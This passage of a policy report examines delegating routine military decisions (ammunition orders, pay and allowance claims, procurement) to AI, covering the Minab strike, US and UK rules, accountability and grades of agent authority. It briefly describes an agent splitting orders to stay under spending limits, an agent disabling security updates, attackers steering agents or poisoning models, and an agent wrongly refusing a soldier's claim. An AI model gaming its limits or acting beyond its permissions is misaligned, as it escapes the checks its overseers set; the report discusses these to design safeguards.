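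5. *Do many small cases add up to a large one?* Overpaying by $5 on one order is trivial, but doing so 10,000 times a day costs about $18 million a year. A single software fault can also affect every unit at once, while clerks tend to make different mistakes. Small choices can even amount to a policy that nobody adopted. If a scheduling program slightly favours newer trucks each time it assigns a repair slot, the units with old trucks will eventually have few that run.

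6. *Would war change the answers?* The official should answer the other questions again on the assumption that units are moving, communications are failing and an enemy is trying to corrupt the data. Wood and colleagues discuss the example of software that predicts maintenance needs. It learns from old records, which may contain little about the worst failures because those often destroy both the equipment and its data. In a war of attrition, an army might also choose to do only basic maintenance on equipment it expects to lose soon, and the software might adapt badly to that choice. War also leaves less time to catch errors. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning about targeting in September. They said that AI shortens the time people have to intervene, so human approval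 may not be enough to keep control.

### A proposal for supplying the artillery

Ammunition resupply is a good test of these questions because it looks like ordinary warehouse work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers how AI could help keep Army artillery units supplied. The proposed system does not exist, although some of its parts may be in development.

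They would probably build it as an extension of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence with other military data and helps staff process targets. With Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Guns that receive targets faster also run out of shells sooner, and the staff who arrange new deliveries still coordinate by voice, email and chat.

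| Step | How staff do it now | What software could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the need | Estimate it from the pace of operations, planned targets and the enemy's situation | Calculate it from the target information already in Maven |
| Count the stock | Collect reports in which firing units list their stock, their use and their needs for the next 24 to 72 hours; the reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate | Gather the counts digitally, in near-real time |
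| Write the order | Check the units' figures, find out what the supply chain has available and write the order by hand | Keep a draft order up to date, ready for a commander to review and send |
| Plan and run the deliveries | Match transport to routes, and coordinate with supply points, receiving units and the commanders whose ground the convoy will cross | Generate routes and schedules from a live map, as parcel companies do |

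In the table, a commander reviews each draft order, so the software is only decision support. But later in the study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a tool that would "automate munitions ordering" and generate delivery plans "ready to be executed", so some orders might go out without a commander's review.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to be less of a problem than the data, since parcel companies already solve similar scheduling problems. The Army's figures on shells, trucks and crews are spread across individual firing units, depots and transport companies, where staff keep them in spreadsheets, slides and notebooks, and sometimes only in their heads. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that this data "is warfighting information", although the military often treats it as local administrative data.

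In one example from air planning, a target requires four missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each, and two pilots are free to fly them. The planning software can't determine whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile unless it has their training records. A clerk who updates those records may think of the job as paperwork, but one wrong entry could put an unqualified pilot on the mission or rule out a qualified one.

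Units are often reluctant to share such data because they fear others will misread it or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, but want the units to help design the new system instead of withholding their files. The person who maintains a spreadsheet may know that a "1" in column F means a truck runs but shouldn't carry a full load. A routing program that reads the cell will not account for this unless somebody writes the rule down.

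The corps has already tried part of the idea. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026) describes two exercises in 2025 in which logistics planners fed Maven artillery fire records from the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software that manages fire missions. The link was unstable in May but held throughout a five-day exercise in August, when a product from another company, Rune Technologies, used the data to generate resupply options.

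In the trial, soldiers at the gun still had to type in the kind and number of rounds, so the planners needed the old status reports to verify what each unit had left. The forecast also assumed that every unit would fire its full ration every day and that every planned delivery would arrive. Payne and Tan, who worked on the project, call both assumptions flawed.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list further risks of such systems. Staff who hand over mental work may think less critically, and automation bias may lead them to accept a bad plan. Officers may stop cross-checking figures because they assume the software has already done so. Leaders who see a plan produced in minutes may cut the people and time available for the remaining judgements. The data may be incomplete or unlike the software's training data. The AI may also fail in ways that current tools can't reliably detect, and can report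 a wrong answer with high confidence.

The evidence for these risks comes from research on other systems, and nobody has yet measured them in this one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest reducing them by giving language models narrow roles, designing better screens, and training and certifying users. They also point out that staff could use the time saved to review plans and compare alternatives. That benefit depends on commanders, who could demand more plans instead.

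### The same order in peacetime and in combat

Suppose a battery is training at its home range and the software sends its ammunition orders without review. The worst likely error is the wrong fuze or too few shells, which would end a day's firing early. The gunners would notice when they opened the crates, and could borrow rounds or fire another day. The order affects nobody's pay or career. It could affect health, because shells are dangerous to move and store, but the people handling them would still follow the usual safety rules.

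Later decisions do depend on a battery's ammunition order, because it affects stock levels and budgets. Payne and Tan look forward to a time when a battery's firing could automatically trigger production at a factory. If that happened, a year of slightly inflated figures from many batteries could lead the factory to make the wrong shells. An official could still reasonably call the order routine if it covers common training rounds, stays within the battery's allotment and draws on local stock. An order for scarce long-range missiles would not meet those conditions.

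In combat, the software and the form may be the same, but the answers are much worse. A battery could run out of shells while infantry depend on its fire, or a convoy could drive into an ambush to deliver shells nobody needed, so the question about health now concerns the lives of the infantry and the drivers. The gunners would notice a shortage quickly, but if they have six hours of shells left and a delivery takes eight, the guns will have nothing to fire for two hours even if someone spots the error immediately.

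The order also affects the choice of targets. Field Artillery Professional Bulletin's *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* describes an Army pilot project in which planners gave a language model, CamoGPT, their ammunition forecasts and other data. Within minutes it produced several targeting options with resupply forecasts. If the ammunition figures in such a system are wrong, a commander may choose a plan that the guns lack the ammunition to complete, or reject one that they could have completed.

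Small errors add up faster too. If each of ten convoys has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that all ten arrive is only about 11 per cent, and on average two will fail. Batteries that all rely on a forecast that every convoy will arrive could run short on the same day.

Some parts of the work, such as reminding a unit that its stock report is late, stay routine even in combat, but sending the order does not. An official who delegates that step in peacetime should therefore state when the delegation ends, for example when the unit receives deployment orders.

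It is harder to end the habit of relying on AI tools than to withdraw permission to use them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend introducing these tools during exercises and real operations so that staff gain experience with them. This is sensible, but exercises would also teach staff to trust the software in the conditions where it is most likely to be right.

Booking a training room, by contrast, is routine whichever question we ask. The worst likely error is a double booking. The two instructors would discover it at the door, and one would move to another room or come back the next day. Nobody loses pay, and hardly any later decision depends on which room the class used. Even a hundred double bookings a year would waste only some mornings. War would not raise the stakes, because a unit about to deploy either no longer needs the room or takes it without a booking.

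### Frequent decisions with serious consequences

The word "routine" can mislead because it describes how often people make a decision rather than what depends on it. A clerk may update a thousand records a month, and one of them may matter more than the rest of the office's work that year yet look no different from the others. An official who delegates "routine" updates would then be delegating that one too.

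Wood and colleagues come close to this view. They consider language models "highly risky" even for back-office tasks because everyday bureaucracy has such a large effect on military planning. Their immediate concern is security, because developers train these models largely on text from the public internet, where an adversary can plant misleading material. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned examples could compromise a model.

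That argument applies to language models, not to a fixed script that copies part numbers. Wood and colleagues are also less worried about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching policy documents, because staff use it more to find text than to write it. The objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns the records themselves, as a strike in Iran in 2026 showed.

### The outdated record behind the Minab strike

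On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. US records still described the site as an Iranian military facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images from 2017 showed walls separating the school from the military compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings.

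*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of the records. An analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database the US uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

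The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. The Straits Times reported then that officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. The public account therefore comes from anonymous officials, many of whom spoke to one outlet, Bloomberg.

But other reporting supports the point about the records. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited a New York Times report that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN's sources also said the intelligence was out of date. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a neglected record contributed to the strike, though it was not the only cause.

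CNN's sources put much of the blame on a decision to ignore warnings. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources instead said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or different software, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

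Staff also had little time to check. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

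Minab is relevant because the failure looked minor at the time, although it was people who failed to update the record, not an AI to which the decision had been delegated. In 2019, the entry for one building in a country the US was not bombing would have seemed easy to correct later. A reviewer who asked which later decisions relied on the entry, and whether war would change the answers, would have seen the danger. One who asked only whether a mistake might cause a mission to fail could have missed it, because an air campaign can succeed militarily even after hitting a school.

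Staff may not have time to correct old records once a crisis begins. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the mid-2010s some target data for places the US had treated as low priority, such as Syria, were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the US began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical updates took more than a year.

Minab is also an argument for using AI in record-keeping. An automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps might have flagged the school for a person to check, and a program can do this without having the authority to change the record. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

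### Ranking decisions by risk

Defenders of delegation can reply that armed forces already rank decisions by risk, not frequency. Under U.S. Army guidance, staff describe each hazard as a risk to the force or the mission and grade the overall risk as low, medium, high or extremely high. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 90-802* treats risk management as part of daily operations and decisions rather than a separate programme.

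Britain applies the same idea directly to AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI in defence, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires every team that uses or develops AI to assess the ethical risks, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The panel saw a toolkit that begins with a quick triage, then uses the likely impact and its probability to determine who must take responsibility for the risk. Projects with significant ethical or legal risks go to senior oversight bodies or ministers, according to *The UK's AI Principles*.

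Armies also routinely delegate to junior staff. A private issues stores, a corporal records fuel use and a lieutenant approves leave. Their superiors accept that some of these decisions will be wrong, because checking every one would take too much time. Software that handles equally minor decisions could work under similar limits.

This reply answers much of the objection. If "routine" means a low grade on a scale of consequences, an official can use the word without assuming that frequent decisions are harmless. But the accuracy of the grade depends on what the grader knows. According to the U.S. Army guidance, placing a hazard on its colour-coded matrix is subjective. An analyst who graded the Minab entry in 2019 without knowing who used the database might well have called the risk low. The British assessments cover teams and projects, so one grade could apply to both a trivial record and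 a vital one.

The risk also depends on whether a junior soldier or a program makes the decisions. A corporal may make a few dozen in a day and can ask a sergeant about an odd one, whereas a program can make thousands before anyone looks. The corporal will also know when a war has started, but the program will carry on as before unless someone changes its settings.

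## What the rules require and who answers for the decision

When a war begins, somebody should change the settings of any program that handles ammunition orders. An officer looking for a rule that assigns this job will find that the strictest American rules on military AI concern weapons. The rules that cover routine decisions are more general, and one of the most relevant ceased to apply in June 2026.

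### The weapons directive and its exclusions

Directive 3000.09 is the best-known Pentagon rule on machine decisions. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles.

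The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, to unarmed vehicles or to cyber tools, however autonomous they are. It therefore excludes a program that orders truck hoses, a driverless truck that delivers them and an agent that closes network alerts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it also does not extend to programs that analyse intelligence or recommend targets, which are much closer to a strike. A forecast of how many shells a battery will need is further from a strike than those programs are, so the directive would not cover it even if a commander used it to choose targets.

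Some of the directive's design rules for weapons would also suit a supply office. A weapon's screen must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A materiel manager similarly needs to know whether an agent has already sent an order or is waiting for approval.

The directive's current text may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and the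 Pentagon does not appear to have published one since.

Congress may also legislate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes draft defence bills in both chambers on autonomous weapons and military AI. One section of the House Armed Services Committee's draft would update policy on "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems", which is broad enough to include a requisition agent. Neither bill was law in early December 2026.

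### Five principles and six tenets

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, are more useful to an officer who wants to automate pay queries, because they cover every kind of AI. The Department of Defense (2022) strategy for implementing them refers to "combat and non-combat applications".

The department has five principles for AI. "Responsible" means that personnel stay answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the AI and can audit it. "Reliable" means that the AI has explicit, well-defined uses and that the department tests it for those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can disengage or deactivate the AI when it behaves in unintended ways.

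The requirement for well-defined uses is probably the hardest for the Pentagon's newer tools to meet. A bot that cleans up records after a contract award meets it, but a language model that any staff member can turn into an agent does not until somebody writes down what each agent is for and what it must leave alone.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, added the six responsible AI tenets in a memo of 26 May 2021. They concern the organisation more than the software, and cover governance, users' trust, the development and purchase of AI, the setting of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. The 2022 strategy turned them into tasks for particular offices. One task was to give users a way to report concerns, which would help a clerk who notices an agent rejecting valid claims. Another was to consider a procedure for checking systems against the ethical principles,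 but only for "warfighting capabilities".

The tenets have less authority than their wording suggests. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review published in October 2026, described them as a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She said the department had signalled that staff should implement them, but the review found that project teams do so unevenly. Hegseth's January order to bring all AI guidance into line with his own memorandum does not appear to have abolished them, since the auditors were still using them as a standard nine months later.

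The position of the office in charge of them, the CDAO, has also been unsettled. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two documents meant to define the CDAO's role were still drafts in June 2024. By October 2026 the Pentagon had a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). This office is apparently the CDAO renamed.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a formal Pentagon instruction on software, issued in September 2026, makes developers fully accountable for code that AI generates. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety, and the team must record which models and versions it used.

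There appears to be no equivalent rule for decisions that AI generates. If a clerk asks an AI to write a script that rejects incomplete claims, the instruction settles who is accountable for the script, but it gives much less guidance if the AI reads the claims and rejects them itself. It is also unclear whether an agent built on GenAI.mil counts as code, since it may consist of a few paragraphs of plain English.

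### High-impact AI and the national security exemption

The most specific protection for people is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets rules for "high-impact" AI across the federal government, including the Pentagon. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy, safety or access to government services. This is the definition as the Department of Homeland Security has adopted it, reported in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

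Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. They must also offer the people it affects a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements but must give written reasons.

The memorandum exempts national security systems, a category that usually excludes the Pentagon's routine business systems. A pay agent on a business system should therefore follow the high-impact rules. The same agent could be exempt if it ran inside a system that also handles command and control, even though its effect on soldiers' pay would be the same.

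Few supply decisions would count as high-impact, because an order for a hose hardly affects anyone's rights. An order for brake parts might count if the software chose the part and nobody checked that it fitted. Decisions about pay, promotion and benefits are much clearer cases, but a lot depends on how "principal basis" is interpreted. An analyst who refuses a claim after reading an AI summary can say that the claim file was the basis and the summary only a convenience.

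Homeland Security's policy, which does not bind the Pentagon, has a stricter rule for government benefits. Staff may not deny them solely on the basis of AI output. Under the revised policy, using AI for support functions such as translation does not count as relying on it, and the chief AI officer may now waive the prohibition where law and government-wide policy allow.

Until June 2026, separate rules governed AI in national security systems. The governance framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, prohibited some uses and set conditions on others. One category covered AI that significantly influenced decisions about federal personnel, including the pay, promotion or dismissal of service members. This category was the closest match in American policy to the personnel decisions the Army now wants AI to support.

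NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that the order calls for updated AI policies across the military and intelligence agencies. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC said the order pays lip service to constitutional rights.

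The replacement was also due by 3 September. The White House wanted it to match the rules for other systems, such as those in M-25-21, as far as appropriate. No public version seems to have appeared, and part of the wider policy will be classified. For now, NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy, and requires AI that people can monitor and correct. It also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

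The defence act for fiscal year 2026 could eventually supply more detail. Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to assess AI models. The advocacy group ARI says the team's work is to include risk levels based on how people use a system and a process for reviewing and approving each use. This would come closer to grading decisions than the existing grades for whole systems do. LawAI explains that section 1535 requires a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee's work includes assessing whether commanders can keep oversight and whether people can override the AI, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

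### Work reserved for officials

US law reserves "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that employees must perform them, including decisions that require discretion in applying government authority. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving advice, so a tool that drafts or recommends raises few problems.

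Deciding what the government will buy and awarding contracts are reserved for government officials. But procurement rules have long allowed an agency to let a contractor buy supplies within set price ranges and under other reasonable conditions. An AI agent that orders hoses under $200 would fit the same pattern.

Congress was thinking of contractors, though, and it is unclear how the limits apply to software. The Defense Logistics Agency could argue that its employees made the decisions behind its 10,000 automated orders a day in advance, when they wrote the rules. That argument is convincing for a fixed rule, but less convincing for a language model that reads a soldier's letter and decides whether the circumstances count as hardship, because no employee has exercised that discretion beforehand.

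The argument weakens further if a vendor runs the model and can change how it behaves. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by requiring safeguards against vendors materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The official who approves a change then has some responsibility for its effects.

| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | Pay, benefits and personnel | Supply and contracting |
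|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text is the latest public version; update ordered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Department policy | Covered | Covered |
| Responsible AI tenets, 2021 | Memo | Covered | Covered |
| M-25-21 on high-impact AI | In force, except for national security systems | Covered if AI is a principal basis for the decision | Rarely covered |
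| National security framework, 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | No longer covered | No longer covered |
| NSPM-11 | In force; detailed policy apparently unpublished | General duties only | General duties only |
| Instruction on AI-generated code | In force since September 2026 | Covers the code | Covers the code |
| Limits on inherently governmental work | In force; written for contractors | Restrict outsourcing of decisions | Restrict outsourcing of decisions |

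### Britain and the allied principles

Britain has put more of its policy into one document, Joint Service Publication 936, which binds the whole ministry and covers AI in administration as well as in front-line operations. Each part of the ministry has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The paper lists 17 organisations, including Defence Business Services, which handles much of the ministry's personnel administration and pay. The officers oversee training and governance, and each year they submit a statement, backed by auditable evidence, on whether their organisation follows the rules.

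Senior AI officers do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for putting them into operation. Local managers handle most risks and pass the serious ones upwards. A senior officer at Defence Business Services would therefore have to explain why the organisation lacked a proper check on its pay software, but someone else would have to explain why the software underpaid a particular corporal. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its progress "formative" and reports early success with working-level AI officers inside units. That corporal's pay clerk could find these officers easier to reach.

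British data-protection law gives people safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by solely automated means. These include the chance to contest the decision and have a person review it. None of the Pentagon's AI policies provides such safeguards. The British law has exemptions for national security and defence, but a ministry would find it hard to use them to justify refusing human review of a travel claim.

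NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They resemble the American ones but put lawfulness first, and they call for clear human responsibility. The principles guide members but don't give soldiers or suppliers a procedure to follow.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The military AI capabilities it covers include payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion systems. Its measures include training the people who use or approve such systems to guard against automation bias. The declaration has no legal force, and it limits senior officials' oversight to "high-consequence applications", so each government can decide whether a promotion system counts as one.

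### A housing allowance refused

Suppose a sergeant in the US Army marries and applies for the higher housing allowance for soldiers with dependants. An AI agent compares her marriage certificate with her service record, finds two spellings of her surname and refuses the claim. Nobody reviews the refusal, which costs her $350 a month for eight months, until a clerk at her next post spots the mistake. The agents that the Army announced in August 2026 should not have the authority to refuse a claim, because specialists are to keep control of benefit decisions.

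The sergeant first needs to know why the agent refused the claim. Federal administrative law generally requires an agency that denies a written request to give a brief statement of its grounds. The agent can produce one, such as "the documents do not establish eligibility". But a language model generates its explanation as it does any other text, so the explanation may not reflect what caused the refusal. To find the cause, an investigator would need the documents the agent read, the version of the policy and model it used, and the name of the official who let it refuse claims without review.

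She might have even less basis for a challenge if she had only asked a chatbot whether she qualified. If it said no and she never applied, the Army has not refused her anything, so it owes her no statement of reasons. She may also have trouble holding the Army to mistaken advice. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder who had asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The staff told him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Court held that an official's mistaken advice cannot entitle someone to money that a statute does not allow.

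Companies have less protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A soldier who gets a wrong answer about a statutory deadline could be worse off than that passenger.

Our sergeant did apply, and she was entitled to the money, so her position is better. She would normally start with her unit's pay staff, who may be able to fix the record in a day. If they refuse, she can go to the Army Board for Correction of Military Records, a panel of civilians that can correct an error or remove an injustice. She generally has three years from discovering the error to apply, although the board can excuse a late application. Congress gives the boards up to 18 months to decide most cases, and she could be short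 of rent while she waits. She could also sue for the money in the US Court of Federal Claims.

To correct her record, the board only has to establish that she was married and eligible, not why the agent failed. If nobody tells the people who run the agent, it will go on refusing soldiers whose surnames have two spellings, and those who don't appeal will stay underpaid. An appeal system designed for individual clerical errors can miss a fault that affects hundreds of people in the same way.

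The Army would pay the missing $2,800 from public funds. The sergeant would usually get no interest and nothing for her overdraft charges. She would also have difficulty suing for damages, because the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* decision bars service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service. The vendor would owe her nothing under its contract with the Army, because she is not a party to it, but the Army might recover something if the software failed to meet the contract's terms.

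Officials who certify government payments can be personally liable for an improper one, although they can often obtain relief if they acted in good faith. They do not face the same liability for failing to make a payment that was due. An official who sets how closely two surnames must match therefore has a reason to make the agent strict, which makes it more likely to withhold a payment the sergeant is owed.

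The law on payments shows that Congress can assign responsibility for decisions nobody reviews. An agency head who decides that sampling is worthwhile may allow staff to check only a statistical sample of payment vouchers up to a set amount. A certifying official who follows the procedure in good faith is not liable for an error in a voucher outside the sample, as long as the agency diligently tries to recover the money. An AI agent that refuses benefits could operate under similar terms, with the agency required to find and repay the people the agent shortchanged.

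### Who answers for the refusal

The commander of the personnel office answers for the decision in the broadest sense, because Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but leaves them responsible for what their command does. The sergeant's member of Congress can therefore write to the commander. But this responsibility does little to establish fault, because a commander whose staff resolve hundreds of thousands of cases a year can't know about one surname.

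The official who let the agent refuse claims without review is a better candidate to answer for the decision. That person could have asked how often the agent rejected valid claims and whether an applicant could reach a human. A security authorisation concerns only the data, so it does not count as approval for the agent to refuse claims without review.

If the office built the agent itself, the builder knows most about it. Under the five ethical principles, personnel remain responsible for AI capabilities they develop, but the builder may be a staff sergeant who spent two afternoons with Agent Designer and has since moved to Germany. If the sergeant built the tool to draft replies and a supervisor later used it to decide claims, it would be unfair to blame only the sergeant. The office would need a record of that change to separate the builder's responsibility from the supervisor's.

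The vendor should answer for product faults that it knew about or should have found. A vendor that sold software to summarise cases could reasonably object to being held responsible if the Army let the software refuse them. It would have a poor excuse if it had promised reliable name matching but never tested hyphenated names. Much depends on the contract, including the vendor's terms of use.

### Whether delegation leaves a gap in responsibility

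The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In this argument, people deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and controlled, but the makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do. The machine can't deserve blame either, and punishing it would be pointless. So for some harms, there will be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

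Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that everyone who designs, buys, tests, approves or uses a system is responsible for it, but in different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and they can apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault or a procurement officer who skipped the checks. Santoro is writing about targeting, but his argument is easy to apply to a pay office.

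Routine decisions fall under the long-standing military rule that a commander who delegates a task still answers for it. People sometimes call this "command responsibility", which is misleading. In international criminal law, that term covers superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It doesn't fit a case such as a program wrongly leaving an allowance unpaid, because the error is not a war crime and the program is not a subordinate in the legal sense.

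Under that rule, the Army has to correct the sergeant's pay whether or not anyone was at fault, so the gap doesn't prevent repair. The rule also weakens the argument about foresight. Anyone could have predicted that the agent would refuse some valid claims, even though nobody could have predicted that it would mishandle this particular surname. A person decided to let it refuse claims without review, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

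Santoro's article adds that any system that sorts cases has to balance two kinds of error, and that people set this balance in advance. In the sergeant's case, the errors are paying someone who is not entitled and refusing someone who is. Whoever decided how closely the surnames had to match set that balance for every applicant, and has more to answer for than an analyst who sees a single file.

The reply is weaker on blame. Military justice can punish a service member for dereliction of duty only if that person had the duty in the first place. If no rule required the approving official to test the agent's refusals, or required anyone to review them afterwards, each person can truthfully say the job was someone else's. Military law does not usually apply to an engineer at a software company. Santoro accepts that the armed forces still need to extend their existing framework to the new roles.

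Delegating a decision to software also removes the person who used to handle it. When a clerk wrongly refused a claim, the sergeant's commander could ask the clerk why, and the clerk's supervisor could check whether the same person had made the mistake before. With the agent, an investigator has only the records somebody thought to keep. The gap in accountability is real in such cases, but it arises more because nobody was assigned the duties or kept the records than because machines are unpredictable.

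Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that a specific person in the chain of command should be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Naming someone for every routine order, such as one for a hose, would be impractical, but naming someone for each type of delegated decision would be manageable, provided that a successor was named when that person moved on. For example, if the staff sergeant who built the allowance agent leaves for Germany, someone else should immediately become answerable for its refusals.

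## How much authority to give the system and which checks to keep

The person who answers for an AI agent that orders spare parts must decide which orders it may place without approval, and how to limit the damage when it gets one wrong. The first question is whether the task needs doing at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, suggests that organisations consider cutting low-value processes instead of automating them. If a finance check has passed every cheap hose order for three years, abolishing the check may be safer than giving it to an AI. For the work that remains, the guidance advises using agents only on "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

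### Four grades of authority

The most cautious choice is to have a materiel manager approve every order, so that any mistake the manager notices never reaches the supplier. The manager's changes also show the office where the agent goes wrong. But the office may save little time if the manager reads every order closely, and approval may become a formality if the manager reads them quickly. An approval rate of 99.8 per cent could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the manager has stopped reading the orders.

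An office can instead approve only the exceptions. At the Defense Logistics Agency, staff already see only the automated contract orders that fail the software's rules. Reviewers then have more time for each case, and the cases they see are more likely to be wrong. The office can pick cases using facts that anyone can check, such as the price, the type of item or whether the decision takes money from a soldier. It can also have the AI flag cases in which it has low confidence, but an AI can be confident and wrong, and then nobody would review the case. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve. A sensible compromise is to let the AI add cases for review but never remove them.

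With a delay for veto, the agent announces an order and places it some hours later unless someone objects. The notice can go to the people who know most about the case, such as a mechanic who may know that the truck is about to be scrapped, which a manager could not tell from the order. A four-hour delay matters little for a part that takes three weeks to arrive, but an intruder on a network could do a lot of harm in that time. Silence also counts as consent, so a bad order can go through because the mechanic is asleep, on leave, out of radio contact or no longer opening forty notices a day.

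Sample review, in which staff check only some of the agent's decisions, gives the agent the most freedom. It takes little work, interrupts no one, and lets the office estimate how often the agent is wrong. But staff find wrong orders only after they have gone out, so sample review suits decisions that are easy to reverse.

One agent can work under several of these arrangements. It might order hoses under sample review but need a manager's approval to order brake parts. An agent that handles housing allowances could approve clear claims by itself, while a person would read any claim before the office refused it.

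### Limits, logs and a way to stop

If the office limits only the price of each order, an agent that may place 5,000 orders a day of up to $200 each can still spend $1 million a day. The office also needs a daily limit, and a limit for each unit would reveal unusual requests, such as a truck company ordering forty hoses. The agent might also split a $900 order into five smaller ones to stay under the price limit and complete the request. This would be "specification gaming", in which an AI achieves its goal in a way its designers did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has to keep a computer system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The finance software should enforce the spending limits, because the agent may misapply limits written into its instructions, or an attacker may persuade it to ignore them.

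Access rights determine how much an attacker can do with an agent. In one of the directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent without setting off an alert. An ordering agent needs to read stock levels and create orders below the cap, but doesn't need to edit contracts or approve payments for its own orders.

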